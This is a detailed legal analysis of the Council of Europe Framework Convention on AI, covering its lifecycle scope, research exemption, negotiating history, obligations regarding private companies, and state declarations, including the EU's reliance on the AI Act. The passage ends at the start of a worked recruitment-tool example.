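# The scope of the Council of Europe Framework Convention on AI: lifecycle activities, private actors and national security

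## What does the convention cover when it covers "activities within the lifecycle" of AI?

The Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence, a treaty of the Council of Europe, is the first binding international agreement on AI. Its full title also names human rights, democracy and the rule of law. The Committee of Ministers adopted the convention on 17 May 2024, and it opened for signature in Vilnius on 5 September 2024. Article 1 states that human rights, democracy and the rule of law should hold throughout the "activities within the lifecycle of artificial intelligence systems" (Council of Europe, 2024). The lifecycle includes every stage of a system's existence, from planning and design to retirement.

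The Council of Europe is an organisation of 46 European states, based in Strasbourg. It is separate from the European Union, although all 27 EU countries belong to both. The EU can pass laws that apply directly in its member states. The Council of Europe works mainly through treaties, such as the 1950 European Convention on Human Rights, and each treaty binds only the states that ratify it. States from outside Europe can join some of these treaties, and the United States, Canada and Japan were among those that took part in negotiating the convention on AI.

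A framework convention sets out broad principles and leaves states wide discretion over how to carry them out, while an ordinary convention contains more concrete obligations. Stoyanova (2025), in *Council of Europe Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence*, notes that the format is an exception among Council of Europe treaties and traces the choice to a 2020 feasibility study by CAHAI, the ad hoc committee that first explored a treaty. CAHAI reasoned that detailed duties for AI might be premature, that rigid rules might obstruct innovation, and that states would bind themselves more readily to a framework convention. The convention's preamble leaves room for later instruments on specific issues.

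Only states and the European Union take on obligations under the convention, so a company that trains or sells an AI system has no duty under it. Each Party must adopt or keep laws, administrative rules or other measures that give effect to the convention, which affects companies only through those measures. Article 3(1)(b) lets Parties choose how to deal with private actors.

### Signatures and ratifications

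The convention is not yet in force. Article 30(3) requires five ratifications, including at least three by Council of Europe member states. The convention then enters into force on the first day of the month after a three-month wait. The Dutch government's treaty database (Overheid.nl, *Council of Europe Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence*) listed 21 signatories and one ratification on 23 October 2026. Fifteen signatories are member states, including the United Kingdom, Norway, Switzerland and Ukraine. Five are non-member states: Canada, Israel, Japan, the United States and Uruguay. The other is the European Union, which ratified the convention in Chișinău on 15 May 2026 (Council of Europe, 2026).

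The European Union is not a member state of the Council of Europe, so its ratification counts towards the five needed for the convention to enter into force, but not towards the three that must come from member states. At least four more signatories must ratify. No EU country has signed in its own name. The Council of Europe's *Framework Convention Marks Two Years* (2026) describes the Union as the first Party, though strictly a signatory becomes a Party only when the treaty enters into force for it.

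According to Overheid.nl, the United Kingdom, France and Norway had not ratified the convention by October 2026, and France had not signed it. Some websites report that the convention already applies. *Council of Europe Opens Historic AI and Human Rights Treaty for Signatures* (Werner, 2024), in an August 2025 update, gave 1 November 2025 as the date of entry into force and listed all three countries among the ratifying states.

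### The definition and the formula

Article 2 defines an AI system as one that runs on a machine and "infers, from the input it receives, how to generate outputs". These outputs may be decisions, recommendations, predictions or content, and they can affect the physical world or a virtual one. The system's objectives can be explicit or implicit. Under the article, systems vary in how autonomous they are and how much they adapt after deployment, so a model that stops learning once it is in service is still an AI system.

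The negotiators took this wording from the OECD, an intergovernmental economic organisation, which revised its definition on 8 November 2023. The AI Act, the European Union's law on AI, uses a closely matching definition. The key word is "infers". The Explanatory Report, the official commentary that the Council of Europe (2024) issued with the treaty, contrasts AI with simpler software that executes rules written solely by people. A Party may make the definition more precise in its own law but may not narrow it.

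Article 3(1) covers "the activities within the lifecycle of artificial intelligence systems", but only those "that have the potential to interfere" with democracy, human rights or the rule of law.

The treaty contains no definition of the lifecycle. Paragraph 15 of the Explanatory Report fills part of the gap. Drawing on OECD work, the drafters give eight examples of activities:

1. planning and design
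2. collecting and processing data
3. development, which includes building a model or fine-tuning an existing one
4. testing, verification and validation
5. supplying the system or making it available for use
6. deployment
7. operation and monitoring
8. retirement

The stages of the lifecycle do not follow a fixed order. A substantial change to a system or its purpose can start the cycle again, and the decision to retire a system can come at any point while it is running. The word "within" does not exclude work at the edges of the lifecycle, such as a subcontractor's labelling of images. The drafters state in paragraph 14 that they did not use it as a technical term and that it does not limit the concept of the lifecycle.

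The drafters deliberately left the list out of the treaty because the relevant activities depend on the type of technology and on context, and will change over time. A closed list from 2024 would also have been hard to correct, because under Article 28 an amendment takes effect only after every Party has accepted it. Because the eight examples appear only in the Explanatory Report, they carry less weight than treaty text. The report opens with a disclaimer that it is not an authoritative interpretation, and Stoyanova treats it as an aid to interpretation under the Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties, which contains the general rules for interpreting treaties.

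### Roles and risk classes in the AI Act

The AI Act assigns duties by role and by class of system. A provider develops a system and puts it on the market or into service; a deployer uses one. Companies and public bodies can be providers or deployers, and the duties bind them directly. The Act bans some practices and concentrates on systems it classes as high-risk, many of which are used in areas listed in an annex, such as asylum and border control.

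The convention has no such roles or classes. Article 1(2) requires each Party's measures to be "graduated and differentiated" according to the severity and probability of harm, but leaves the grading to the Party. Decisions on bans are also left to each Party. Article 16(4) requires a Party to assess the need for a ban or moratorium only for uses that it considers incompatible with human rights, democracy or the rule of law.

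Stoyanova thinks it too simple to say that the convention protects people less than the AI Act, because systems can leave the Act's high-risk class. Under Article 6(3) of the Act, a system in a listed area leaves the class if it poses no significant risk to health, safety or fundamental rights. The Act presumes this where the system performs, for instance, a preparatory or narrow procedural task, unless it profiles people. A tool that helps officials sort asylum claims might therefore leave the class, but the convention would still cover it because the convention's Article 3(1) contains no threshold of severity.

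The argument is sound about coverage but weaker about protection, because the convention requires fairly general measures from the state, while the AI Act places specific duties directly on providers of high-risk systems.

### Activities or systems

The convention's wording only partly supports the Council of Europe's summary that it "does not regulate technology". In paragraph 12 of the Explanatory Report, the drafters likewise disclaim any intention to regulate AI technologies "as such". On this account, the treaty covers what people do when they build, supply, run or switch off a system.

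In Article 3(1), the words "that have the potential to interfere" can grammatically describe either the activities or the systems. The French text, which is equally authentic, has the same ambiguity because "qui sont susceptibles de porter atteinte" can attach to either noun. The drafters' commentary supports both readings. Paragraphs 12 and 25 refer to systems with the potential to interfere, paragraph 26 repeats the ambiguous phrase, and paragraph 33 attaches the potential to testing, which is an activity. Stoyanova reads the condition as applying to systems.

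The choice can change whether an activity is in scope. Suppose a police force runs a facial recognition system and a technician moves it to a new server. If the condition describes systems, the move is in scope because the system can interfere with privacy. If it describes activities, the move is in scope only if it could itself do harm, for example by exposing the stored faces.

In the reverse case, a public weather service already uses a harmless forecasting model, but the model was trained on phone data that revealed where the phones' owners slept. The forecasts don't interfere with anyone's rights, but collecting the data might, and only the activity reading clearly covers that collection.

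A cautious Party would cover both cases. Article 1 favours a broad reading because it aims to make *activities* consistent with human rights. The test is easy to meet on either view, because "potential" requires no proof of actual harm and Stoyanova finds no threshold of causation or severity in Article 3(1). She is more critical of the text as a whole, which she says creates "analytical confusion" about the role of risk by referring in different places to risks, "adverse impacts" and the "potential to interfere".

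The later articles make the same distinction between activities and systems. The duty to protect human rights in Article 4 and the principles in Articles 7 to 11 apply to activities. Article 5(1) is about systems used to undermine democratic institutions. Articles 12 to 16 also deal largely with systems: their reliability, supervised environments for testing them, information about them for the people they affect, and management of their risks.

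Several duties in Articles 14 and 15 arise only where a system affects human rights "significantly", and the drafters note in paragraph 101 that not every system within Article 3 will meet that test. The convention therefore regulates both activities and systems. The lifecycle formula determines when a Party's duties begin and end, but a Party cannot carry out the more concrete duties without identifying a system and assessing how it affects people.

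### The exemption for research

Article 3(3) excludes research and development from the convention if the system is "not yet made available for use" and nobody is testing it, or doing something similar, in a way that could interfere with human rights, democracy and the rule of law. A university team that trains a model and measures its accuracy on stored data is outside the convention. If the team tries the model on real job applicants whose chances depend on the output, the convention applies to the test, even though the system is unreleased. Article 3(3) clearly links the potential to interfere to the activity, which gives some support to the activity reading of Article 3(1).

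Exempt researchers still have to respect other law. The Explanatory Report says in paragraph 33 that they are expected to follow human rights law, domestic law and the ethical standards of their profession. Article 3(3) also leaves Articles 13 and 25(2) intact. Article 13 calls on Parties to enable controlled environments, such as regulatory sandboxes, where developers can test systems under official supervision. Article 25(2) provides for Parties to exchange information about risks, including those that appear in research.

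Releasing a system ends the research exemption, even for work already done. Under paragraph 34, systems that come out of exempt research must "in principle" comply with the convention once they are available for use, "including in regard to their design and development". One reason, given in the commentary on Article 13, is that developers can deal effectively with certain risks only at the design stage. If the exemption permanently covered design choices, a team could build a discriminatory model in the laboratory and the convention would apply only to its later use.

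A state that wants released systems to comply therefore has to make sure that developers test them and keep records before release, while the exemption still applies. Article 16(2) likewise calls for documentation of risks and, where appropriate, testing before first use.

### A city's welfare system, stage by stage

For example, a city in a state where the convention is in force might build its own system for scoring welfare claims, which learns from past claims and tells caseworkers which ones to check for error or fraud. The Explanatory Report counts municipal bodies as public authorities (paragraph 27), so Article 3(1)(a) applies. The report also lists the distribution of welfare benefits among the uses whose impacts states should consider (paragraph 18). If officials had instead written every scoring rule by hand, the software would probably fall outside Article 2.

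**Planning and design.** The project is research and development on an unreleased system, and the exemption holds for now.

**Data collection.** It is harder to say whether the convention covers this stage. The city copies the files of several thousand former claimants, which affects their privacy even if the system never runs. But Article 3(3) brings only "testing or similar activities" back into scope, and it is debatable whether copying files is similar to testing. Data protection law applies in any case.

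**Development.** Building the model on the city's own computers is exempt.

**Testing** the model by comparing its scores with closed cases is also exempt. The exemption does not cover a pilot that uses the scores to guide checks on live claims, because a wrong score could delay money that someone needs for rent.

The exemption ends when caseworkers receive the system for use in their work. The convention doesn't define "made available for use", but the caseworkers are users, even though one could object that the system hasn't been released outside the city administration. A stricter reading would let any authority that builds its own tools treat them as research indefinitely. Once the exemption ends, the earlier stages count too, including whether the old files reflected biased checks, whether anyone tested for that, and what the city recorded.

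**Deployment and operation.** The convention applies in full, and a system that can cause people to lose their benefits will normally meet the "significantly" test. The state must have measures that give claimants a way to complain to a competent authority and enough information to contest a decision that the score substantially informed. It must also ensure effective procedural safeguards, for which the drafters suggest human review. Monitoring continues throughout. If the city extends the system to housing benefit, the cycle may begin again, and a significant modification calls for new testing where appropriate.

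The convention still applies when the city retires a scoring system, although on the activity reading a government could argue that this step falls outside the scope. A claimant whom the city refused in the last month of operation needs the records, and deleting them could defeat the complaint.

### Criticism of the wording

SecurityWeek quotes Francesca Fanucci, a legal expert at the European Center for Not-for-Profit Law, who calls the convention's principles and obligations "so overbroad and fraught with caveats" that she questions their legal certainty and enforceability. She is criticizing the drafting in general and does not single out the lifecycle formula. The formula's outer limits are fairly clear, since little that anyone does with an AI system falls outside the eight activities. The Council of Europe's Parliamentary Assembly (PACE) had asked for a treaty that would deal with "the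 whole life cycle". The condition about interference and the limits of the research exemption are less clear.

Paragraph 14 of the Explanatory Report presents coverage of the entire lifecycle as one way to make the convention "future proof", and the Council of Europe gives the same reason for keeping it technology-neutral. This is a good argument for an open list of activities, but it does not explain the ambiguity in Article 3(1). A sentence that made clear which noun the condition describes would have lasted just as well. The Conference of the Parties, through which Parties will follow up the convention, may make recommendations on interpretation, but it will have no members until the treaty enters into force.

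## How did the negotiators arrive at this scope?

Article 3 developed between December 2020 and March 2024, over two preparatory papers and five drafts. The drafts show what changed and when, but not which state asked for a change, because the Council of Europe does not make the negotiating record public. When Stoyanova asked in 2025, the secretariat said that the preparatory works, including states' positions, "are not publicly accessible". Outsiders know about those positions mainly from leaks, interviews and a few accounts by people who attended the meetings.

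The secrecy is a long-standing practice. In 1965 PACE asked the Committee of Ministers, the organisation's executive body, to publish the preparatory works of its conventions. The ministers refused, but agreed that a published report could explain each treaty without revealing who had argued for what. The Explanatory Report follows that model.

### CAHAI's two papers

The Committee of Ministers set up CAHAI on 11 September 2019. In the Council of Europe's *Feasibility Study* (2020), CAHAI compared the possible routes to a legal framework. A new protocol to the European Convention on Human Rights would have affirmed rights most strongly, but it was unsuited to detailed requirements and would have brought more cases to an overburdened court. Updating the Council of Europe's data protection treaty would have missed harms that have little to do with personal data. A new treaty avoided both problems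 and could be either an ordinary convention or a framework convention.

A framework convention is flexible, but people cannot normally invoke rights directly under it because each state has to legislate first. CAHAI weighed this format against an ordinary convention, which would give states and companies more legal certainty and could avoid rigidity if the drafters kept its duties general. The conclusion of CAHAI's study still refers to "a convention or framework convention". *Global AI Regulation at a Time of Transformation* (Hoxtell, 2025), an interview-based study of the negotiations, therefore overstates how far the committee had decided when it says that CAHAI made the case for a framework convention.

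Most respondents to a public consultation in spring 2021 supported a binding treaty, but they disagreed about whether it should regulate companies directly. That December, in a paper published as the Council of Europe's *Possible elements of a legal framework on artificial intelligence* (2022), CAHAI recommended that the treaty apply to the development, design and application of AI "irrespective of whether these activities are undertaken by public or private actors". CAHAI also asked for definitions of the lifecycle and of an AI provider, user and subject, and favoured giving individuals some direct rights alongside the duties on states.

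CAHAI left out national defence because the Council of Europe's Statute places defence outside the organisation's remit. It noted that there might be difficulties in covering national security or "dual use" technology, which has both civilian and military applications, but did not decide whether the treaty could cover them. The phrase "potential to interfere", which later became a condition of scope, appears in this paper as a description of the risks the treaty should focus on.

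### The participants

CAI took over in January 2022. All 46 member states took part, along with the European Union and eleven non-member states. Eunews (2024) lists the eleven as the United States, Canada, Mexico, Costa Rica, Peru, Argentina, Uruguay, Australia, Israel, Japan and the Holy See. Civil society groups, companies and academics attended as observers. Meta, Microsoft and AlgorithmWatch were among those at the third plenary in January 2023, according to *ICC Report 3rd CoE CAI Meeting* (2023) by the Swedish branch of the International Chamber of Commerce (ICC Sweden).

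Only member states could vote, but Hoxtell concludes that the United States and the European Commission, which negotiated for the EU, dominated the talks. The Commission received its mandate only in November 2022. Hoxtell's interviewees said Commission officials deliberately slowed the work until then because the AI Act was still under negotiation and they did not want a treaty that conflicted with it.

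### The Zero Draft

The chair's first text, the Council of Europe's *Zero Draft* (2022), was dated 30 June and followed CAHAI closely. Under Article 4, Parties would apply the treaty to the design, development and application of AI throughout a system's lifecycle, whether "public or private actors" carried out the work. The draft defined the lifecycle as "all phases of existence" of a system, from its design to its decommissioning. It defined a provider as anyone who developed a system or had one developed, and a user as anyone who ran one. Either could be a company or a public authority.

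An "artificial intelligence subject" was anyone whose rights or interests were affected by a decision based on AI. They would have had a right to human review of the decision, though domestic law would govern how they exercised it. Article 4 excluded only national defence. Article 8 allowed states to restrict the procedural rights by law on several grounds, including national security, if the restriction was necessary and proportionate.

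Stoyanova reads the provider and user definitions as allowing the treaty to regulate private actors directly. But this draft still placed most duties on states. Article 12, for example, required Parties to impose risk-reduction duties on providers and users under domestic law. The treaty would not itself have bound a bank that used AI to assess loans, but every Party would have had to apply the same treaty rules to the bank as to a ministry. The final convention does not require this.

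She also dates the draft's publication to 30 June 2022, but the document is marked "restricted". Statewatch, a civil liberties organisation, put it online in early 2023 with an introduction titled *Council of Europe convention on artificial intelligence*. Alongside it, Statewatch published the Council of Europe's *Compilation of Comments on the Zero Draft* (2022), in which the secretariat gathered submissions from governments including Andorra, Azerbaijan and Malta. The compilation is rare written evidence of national positions, but it records only first reactions from September 2022, before the main disputes over scope had developed.

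### The closed drafting group

At the September 2022 plenary, the United States proposed limiting the drafting group to potential parties to the treaty. According to ICC Sweden, Canada and the United Kingdom spoke in favour, but the committee never formally approved the idea by consensus. The Council of Europe's record of the January 2023 plenary contradicts this, describing the group's composition as "agreed by the CAI".

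Euractiv, a Brussels news outlet quoted by Statewatch, reported that the secretariat, under pressure from Washington, had recorded the American proposal in the minutes as if the committee had adopted it. The claim about pressure comes from anonymous sources. The claim that the committee made no formal decision is better supported, because ICC Sweden also reported it.

The observers wrote to the chair to complain of "having been excluded" and asked the January plenary for places in the group, or at least permission to watch. A critic on the constitutional law blog Verfassungsblog (2023) contrasted the new arrangement with CAHAI, where civil society observers had attended every meeting for two years. The decision stood, and in July 2023 a group of organisations again regretted their exclusion in a letter that accompanies ECNL's *Council of Europe must not water down their human rights standards*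 (2023).

At the plenary of 1 to 3 February 2023, the chair, Thomas Schneider, called recent leaks of delegations' positions "unacceptable". He denied that confidentiality was meant to curtail transparency and said delegates had to be able to take positions "without being quoted in public". The committee published a revised draft after the meeting.

Schneider's argument is a better reason to ban quoting delegates than to exclude observers. Still, governments had some reason for caution, since positions had already leaked. Officials also told Hoxtell that a states-only group allowed faster and franker talks.

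As a result, Hoxtell reports, the observers could not consult their own members about the drafting group's documents and had little time to comment on the drafts that CAI sent them. They also missed the informal sessions between June and December 2023, at which the drafting group looked for solutions to the outstanding disputes. Still, officials said that civil society arguments influenced both the treaty and the Explanatory Report, and Hoxtell credits the groups with helping to secure the risk and impact assessments in Article 16.

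### The first narrowing

The Council of Europe's *Revised Zero Draft* (2023), dated 6 January, kept the definitions, the defence exclusion and the words "public or private actors". Stoyanova treats it as largely similar to its predecessor, but the scope article, Article 4, changed in an important way. It now covered only systems "used in a context involving issues relating to" human rights, democracy and the rule of law, and tied those contexts to three later provisions. One dealt with decisions by public authorities, another with democratic institutions and the justice system, and the third with services in essential areas such as health, housing, employment and finance.

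The Zero Draft had no such filter, so it would have covered an AI opponent in a computer game, which the revised text probably would not. The chair also removed a separate article that would have banned certain practices, including social scoring that controls access to essential services.

### The American proposal and the July draft

The main dispute was over whether the treaty should cover companies. In early June 2023, Euractiv's *EU's AI ambitions at risk* (2023) quoted wording that the United States had presented at a plenary the week before. A Party could "declare the extent to which this Convention shall apply" beyond AI systems that the state used itself or that others used on its behalf. The treaty would therefore cover the public sector by default, and a government could leave companies out by making no declaration. Euractiv reported that the United Kingdom, Canada and Israel supported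 limiting the treaty to public bodies and that the EU opposed this.

Euractiv had seen the text, so there is little reason to doubt that the proposal existed. Euractiv's account of the secretariat's motives is weaker, since it relies on one anonymous source, who suggested that the secretariat tolerated the idea partly because it hoped Washington would fund work to promote the treaty.

American officials told Hoxtell they took this position because the Biden administration could direct federal agencies and their contractors under its existing powers, but Congress had passed no general AI law that would let it bind private companies. The EU preferred the opposite default, under which the treaty would apply to companies unless a state opted out. This was closer to the AI Act, which covers both the public and private sectors.

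The Council of Europe's *Consolidated Working Draft of the Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence* (2023), dated 7 July, came a month after the American proposal. The chair had removed all mention of public and private actors from the scope article and deleted the definitions of lifecycle, provider, user and subject. The treaty would now apply to the "design, development, use and decommissioning" of AI systems with "the potential to interfere" with human rights, democracy and the rule of law. The draft excluded research and development unless someone tested or used a system in a way that could cause such interference.

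The scope article also no longer excluded defence. Instead, the opening of Chapter III allowed exceptions to the treaty's principles for defence, national security and several other interests, but only where a Party's domestic law and international obligations already permitted them.

The scope article in this draft carries an asterisk, which marks proposals by the chair that the committee had not yet discussed, so the text does not prove that governments had agreed to the changes. The chair had removed the sentence that settled whether companies were covered, without replacing it with another answer. Although the article did not mention companies, it did not exclude them, because it applied to systems regardless of who ran them.

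Stoyanova compares the drafts and concludes that the drafters lowered the concrete level of protection. She points to the removal of the provider and user definitions and of specific rights, such as human review and access to records. The July draft still included a right to know that one is dealing with a machine, but the final text replaced it with a duty on states to "seek to ensure" that people are notified.

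The drafters reduced the protection that CAHAI, which consisted of government representatives, had already recommended. CAHAI had called for equal coverage of companies and a right to human review in the public sector. Its recommendations are better evidence of what states had accepted than the Zero Draft, which was only an opening proposal.

### The options of December 2023

The Council of Europe's *Draft Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence* (2023), dated 18 December, recorded the results of the second reading. The lifecycle returned in the phrase "activities within the lifecycle", this time without a definition. The drafters had also adopted the OECD's wording for AI systems, which business representatives had wanted. The scope article, however, was still a set of competing proposals:

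| Option | Private actors | Research |
|---|---|---|
| A | One rule for all activities that could interfere with human rights, democracy and the rule of law, whoever carries them out | Outside the treaty, unless testing or other use could interfere |
| B | Full application to public authorities and those acting for them; "appropriate steps" for private entities | Mostly outside, with disputed wording; a rival proposal would have included it |
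| C | One general rule, but with a weaker duty to address risks from private entities "progressively" | Nothing in the treaty would prevent research that complied with domestic law |

Option A was the most demanding for companies. Option C began with the same general rule but weakened it through separate clauses on implementation. None of the three included the declaration that states must now make under Article 3(1)(b).

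There were four proposals on national security. Two would have released a Party from applying the treaty to AI that protected "essential" security interests, provided the Party acted consistently with international law, including human rights law. The third, which gave governments the most discretion, would have preserved a Party's ability to take whatever measures "it determines are necessary", consistent with its international obligations. The fourth and strictest would have allowed a Party to restrict particular provisions only where the activities were necessary to protect essential interests and complied with international law. A separate proposal would have excluded national defence altogether.

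The draft does not name the states behind any option. According to Hoxtell's interviewees, the usual roles were reversed on security, with the United States favouring coverage and the EU opposing it. American officials argued that duties on national security would make the treaty harder to join for governments that disregard human rights, such as China's. They also thought democracies should not use security to excuse themselves from the rules. EU governments had insisted on keeping security out of the AI Act and gave the Commission no mandate to include it in the treaty.

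Digital Watch's *Convention on AI faces further dilution following deadlock in negotiations* summarises a Euractiv report and likewise links the security exemptions to the Commission's efforts to align the treaty with the AI Act. Neither account comes from the official record.

### The final compromise

The plenary of 23 to 26 January 2024 ended in stalemate over whether the treaty should cover private companies. According to the law firm Akin Gump's *International Treaty on AI Hits Roadblock on Coverage of Private Companies* (2024), the United States, Canada, Israel, Japan and the United Kingdom threatened not to sign a treaty that applied to the private sector.

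American business groups lobbied for the same result. SIIA's *Tech Industry Coalition Urges Blinken to Resist Private Sector Carveouts* describes a letter in which three technology associations urged the US Secretary of State, Antony Blinken, not to support binding requirements for companies. They were answering a letter from the Center for AI and Digital Policy, an advocacy group, which wanted the convention to cover companies. Hoxtell found that business representatives said little in Strasbourg and that fewer of them attended after July 2023, because they expected no new direct duties. Judging by the associations' letter, some of the industry's effort went into lobbying Washington instead.

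The EU had reasons to compromise. Hoxtell reports that the Commission and many EU governments, including those of France, Germany and Spain, cared more about wide participation than about an ambitious text. The AI Act would bind companies in the EU market whatever the convention said.

CAI agreed the final text in March 2024, and PACE received it as the Council of Europe's *Draft framework convention on artificial intelligence* (2024). Its clause on companies combines parts of several proposals. As in Option B, the treaty applies fully to public authorities and to private actors working for them. The duty to address "risks and impacts" from other private actors resembles Option C, but without the word "progressively". The declaration is similar to the American proposal of June 2023, except that a state *must* now declare how it will deal with companies.

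Hoxtell credits the Commission with that requirement and describes the overall result as a victory for the American opt-in approach. That description is only partly right, because under the American proposal a state that made no declaration would have had no obligations regarding companies, whereas the March text requires every Party to address the risks in some way.

The drafters widened the security exemption by dropping the word "essential", so it covers activities related to any national security interest. They also replaced "if", which had made compliance with international law a condition, with the softer "with the understanding that". Hoxtell counts the reference to human rights law as a success for civil society. If so, the groups had won it before the final round, because all four December proposals already contained such a reference. Three of them also made compliance a condition.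 The drafters brought national defence back as a complete exclusion and added the words "not yet made available for use" to the research exemption.

The March text omits the December draft's article on health and the environment, although the preamble mentions both. Oversight remains in Article 8, and Article 12 still requires measures to promote trust in the outputs of AI systems. Digital Watch had reported during the deadlock that provisions on trust, human oversight, health and the environment were gone, so press accounts of the cuts need checking against the text.

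PACE called the draft's separate treatment of companies a "significant loophole" in an opinion it approved unanimously, according to its announcement. The Ministers' Deputies, who act for the foreign ministers between their meetings, approved the text on 30 April 2024, according to Digital Watch's *Convention on AI and human rights (CoE process)*. The convention still contained the separate rule for companies when the Committee of Ministers adopted it on 17 May.

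## What must a state do about private companies?

Article 3(1) contains one rule for companies that work on the state's behalf and another for the rest of the private sector. Subparagraph (a) requires each Party to apply the whole convention to public authorities and to private actors "acting on their behalf". Subparagraph (b) says each Party "shall address risks and impacts" from all other private activity within the AI lifecycle. Each Party must also declare whether it will do this by applying Chapters II to VI to private actors or taking "other appropriate measures". Those chapters contain most of the convention's substance, including the principles on transparency and discrimination, the remedies and the duty to manage risks.

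### Companies that act for the state

The convention does not define "public authority", but the Council of Europe's Explanatory Report does, following a 1984 recommendation on public liability. The term covers every public-law body, from a municipality to a supranational organisation, and any private person who exercises official powers. A company acts on an authority's behalf when the authority delegates its responsibilities to the company or directs it to act. The report's examples are work under a contract with a public authority, other private provision of public services, and public procurement. Work related to national security is exempt, whoever carries it out.

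Stoyanova compares this boundary with the rules on state responsibility drawn up by the International Law Commission, a United Nations body. Under those rules, a private entity's conduct counts as the state's if the law empowers the entity to exercise governmental authority, or if the entity acts on the state's instructions or under its direction or control. A company that runs a prison and uses AI to assess inmates would normally meet the first test, and a contractor that screens visa files as a ministry instructs would meet the second.

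How the Convention applies to ordinary purchases is less clear. If a ministry licenses software that a firm built for the general market, the ministry's use falls under subparagraph (a). But the firm trained the model before it had any public customer, and neither of the Commission's rules would attribute that work to the state. The drafters' mention of procurement suggests that the purchase must also comply, so before signing, the ministry would have to find out how the firm built the system.

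Stoyanova expects disagreement over the phrase "on behalf" and over which services are public. One test she mentions is whether the state has historically performed the function. This test works better for prisons than for new digital services. She also points out that, under European Court of Human Rights case law, a state keeps its human rights duties when it hands a service to a private body.

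### The duty to address other private activity

Subparagraph (b) requires every Party to address the risks of private companies' AI activities. According to paragraph 29 of the Explanatory Report, a Party cannot merely acknowledge these risks but must adopt or maintain measures to deal with them. A government that did nothing about private AI would therefore be in breach, whatever it had declared. States can choose whether to apply Chapters II to VI to companies, but commentary on the convention can give the mistaken impression that they may leave companies out entirely. For example, Babická and Giacomin, in *Understanding the Scope of the Council of Europe Framework Convention on AI*, an analysis on the international law blog Opinio Juris, write that states will have wide discretion in deciding "whether the Convention applies to private actors".

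The minimum is nevertheless low. Paragraph 29 of the Explanatory Report does not necessarily require new legislation, and it allows "administrative and voluntary measures". Paragraph 20 gives further examples, including official guidance, court decisions and industry agreements that support self-regulation. PACE had concluded in 2020 that voluntary company principles are inadequate for regulating AI. Under the Explanatory Report, however, a government could meet this minimum by combining its existing discrimination law with a code of conduct, if it first assessed the risks.

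The treaty sets two limits on this freedom. The measures must conform with the treaty's object and purpose, and a Party may not use them to limit its international obligations on human rights, democracy and the rule of law.

### Declarations and reservations

A reservation excludes or changes the effect of a treaty provision for the state that makes it. In an Article 3(1)(b) declaration, a state instead chooses one of two methods that the treaty offers, and its underlying duty stays the same. If a state declared that it would take no measures on companies, that would amount to a reservation, which Article 34 prohibits.

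Article 34 permits only one reservation, for federal states. A federal government may take on obligations in line with the constitutional division of powers between itself and its constituent states, as long as the convention applies to the central government. It must recommend the relevant provisions to the constituent states and encourage them to act, but it need not compel them. This could weaken coverage of companies in countries such as Canada, where the provinces regulate most employment.

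A state can make its declaration when it signs or when it ratifies, so a signatory that has not yet made one is not late. A Party can also amend its declaration at any time. The drafters expect Parties that choose other measures to develop their approach as their regulation of the private sector evolves, but they set no deadline. Article 3 does not prevent a Party from switching from full application to other measures.

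### The three declarations on record

The Dutch Treaty Database's *Council of Europe Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence and Human Rights* lists three declarations under Article 3(1)(b). Norway and Ukraine have signed the convention but not ratified it.

| | Norway | European Union | Ukraine |
|---|---|---|---|
| Date | 5 September 2024, at signature | 15 May 2026, at ratification | 15 May 2025, at signature |
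| Method | Apply Chapters II to VI | Apply Chapters II to VI | Other appropriate measures |
| Law named | None | AI Act, with other EU law in support | None |

Ukraine's declaration repeats the treaty's wording and identifies no measures. This probably satisfies Article 3(1)(b), under which states choose between two alternatives, but it provides little of the "legal certainty and transparency" that the drafters wanted from declarations. Norway's is just as short but more informative, because anyone can look up what the chapters require.

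The other 18 signatories have no declaration on record. They include the United Kingdom and the United States, which signed in September 2024; Canada and Japan, which signed in February 2025; and Switzerland, which signed in March 2025. The first four resisted covering companies during the negotiations, so they are more likely to choose other measures, but their signatures do not commit them to either method.

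### The European Union's wording

The EU undertakes to use the AI Act to apply the chapters to private actors "placing on the market, making available and using" AI systems in the EU. This phrase was already in the European Commission's *Annexes to the Proposal for a Council Decision* (2025). EU governments approved ratification in April 2026 in the Council of the EU's *Council Decision (EU) 2026/1080* (2026), and the text that the EU deposited in May differs from the proposal only in minor details.

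Taken literally, the phrase covers the supply and use of a system but not its design, data collection, development, testing or retirement. As in Article 3(1), the grammar allows two readings. The chapters apply to everything the companies do within the lifecycle if "placing", "making available" and "using" identify which companies are covered, but only to supply and use if those words identify which activities are covered.

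The AI Act narrows the difference for companies that sell high-risk systems in the EU, because it requires them to deal with data quality, documentation and risk during development. In its *Explanatory Memorandum to COM(2025)265* (2025), reproduced by EU Monitor, the Commission argues that the Act will protect fundamental rights "throughout the whole AI lifecycle". The Commission also paraphrases the declaration, replacing "making available" with "putting into service", which in the Act includes supplying a system for one's own use. The change probably has little effect, since a company that builds a tool for itself is also using it.

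The phrase matters more for companies that neither sell nor use their systems in the EU. A developer in Lyon that trains a hiring model and sells it only in Brazil falls outside the declaration on either reading. The AI Act does extend to certain businesses outside the EU if people use the system's output in the EU, as the amended text in Osborne Clarke's *AI Act Redline Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) shows.

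Using the AI Act as the main instrument leaves a larger gap, because the Act focuses on high-risk systems, while Chapters II to VI of the convention also apply to less risky ones. The Commission claims only that the Act covers the convention's principles and obligations "to a large extent". Other EU law, such as the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), would have to cover the rest. Anything the declaration leaves out still falls under the basic duty in subparagraph (b), so the EU would have to address the risks from the Lyon developer in some other way.

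The EU has since postponed the Act's rules for high-risk systems, which matter most here. According to the Council of the EU's *Timeline*, the rules for stand-alone high-risk systems now apply from 2 December 2027 instead of 2 August 2026, and those for high-risk systems embedded in products apply from 2 August 2028. In the recitals to *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), lawmakers explain that technical standards and national supervisory arrangements were late, which made compliance more burdensome than expected.

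The amending regulation took effect on 27 July 2026, ten weeks after the EU ratified the convention. The delay to the Act's rules does not put the EU in breach, because the convention is not in force. But if enough signatories ratified by the end of December 2026, the convention would enter into force on 1 April 2027, eight months before the rules for stand-alone systems apply. During those months the EU would have to rely on the parts of the Act that already apply and on its other laws.

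The regulation also weakened the Act's duty on companies to ensure that their staff understand AI, and added a ban on systems that generate non-consensual intimate images or child sexual abuse material. Because the EU's declaration refers to the Act, such amendments can change how the EU carries out the convention even if the declaration stays the same.

### One recruitment tool under three declarations

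Suppose the convention is in force, and Norway and Ukraine have ratified it without changing their declarations. A private firm sells a supermarket chain software that ranks job applicants. Neither company acts for a public authority, so subparagraph (b) applies. If a public hospital bought the same software, the hospital's use would fall under subparagraph (a) in every Party.

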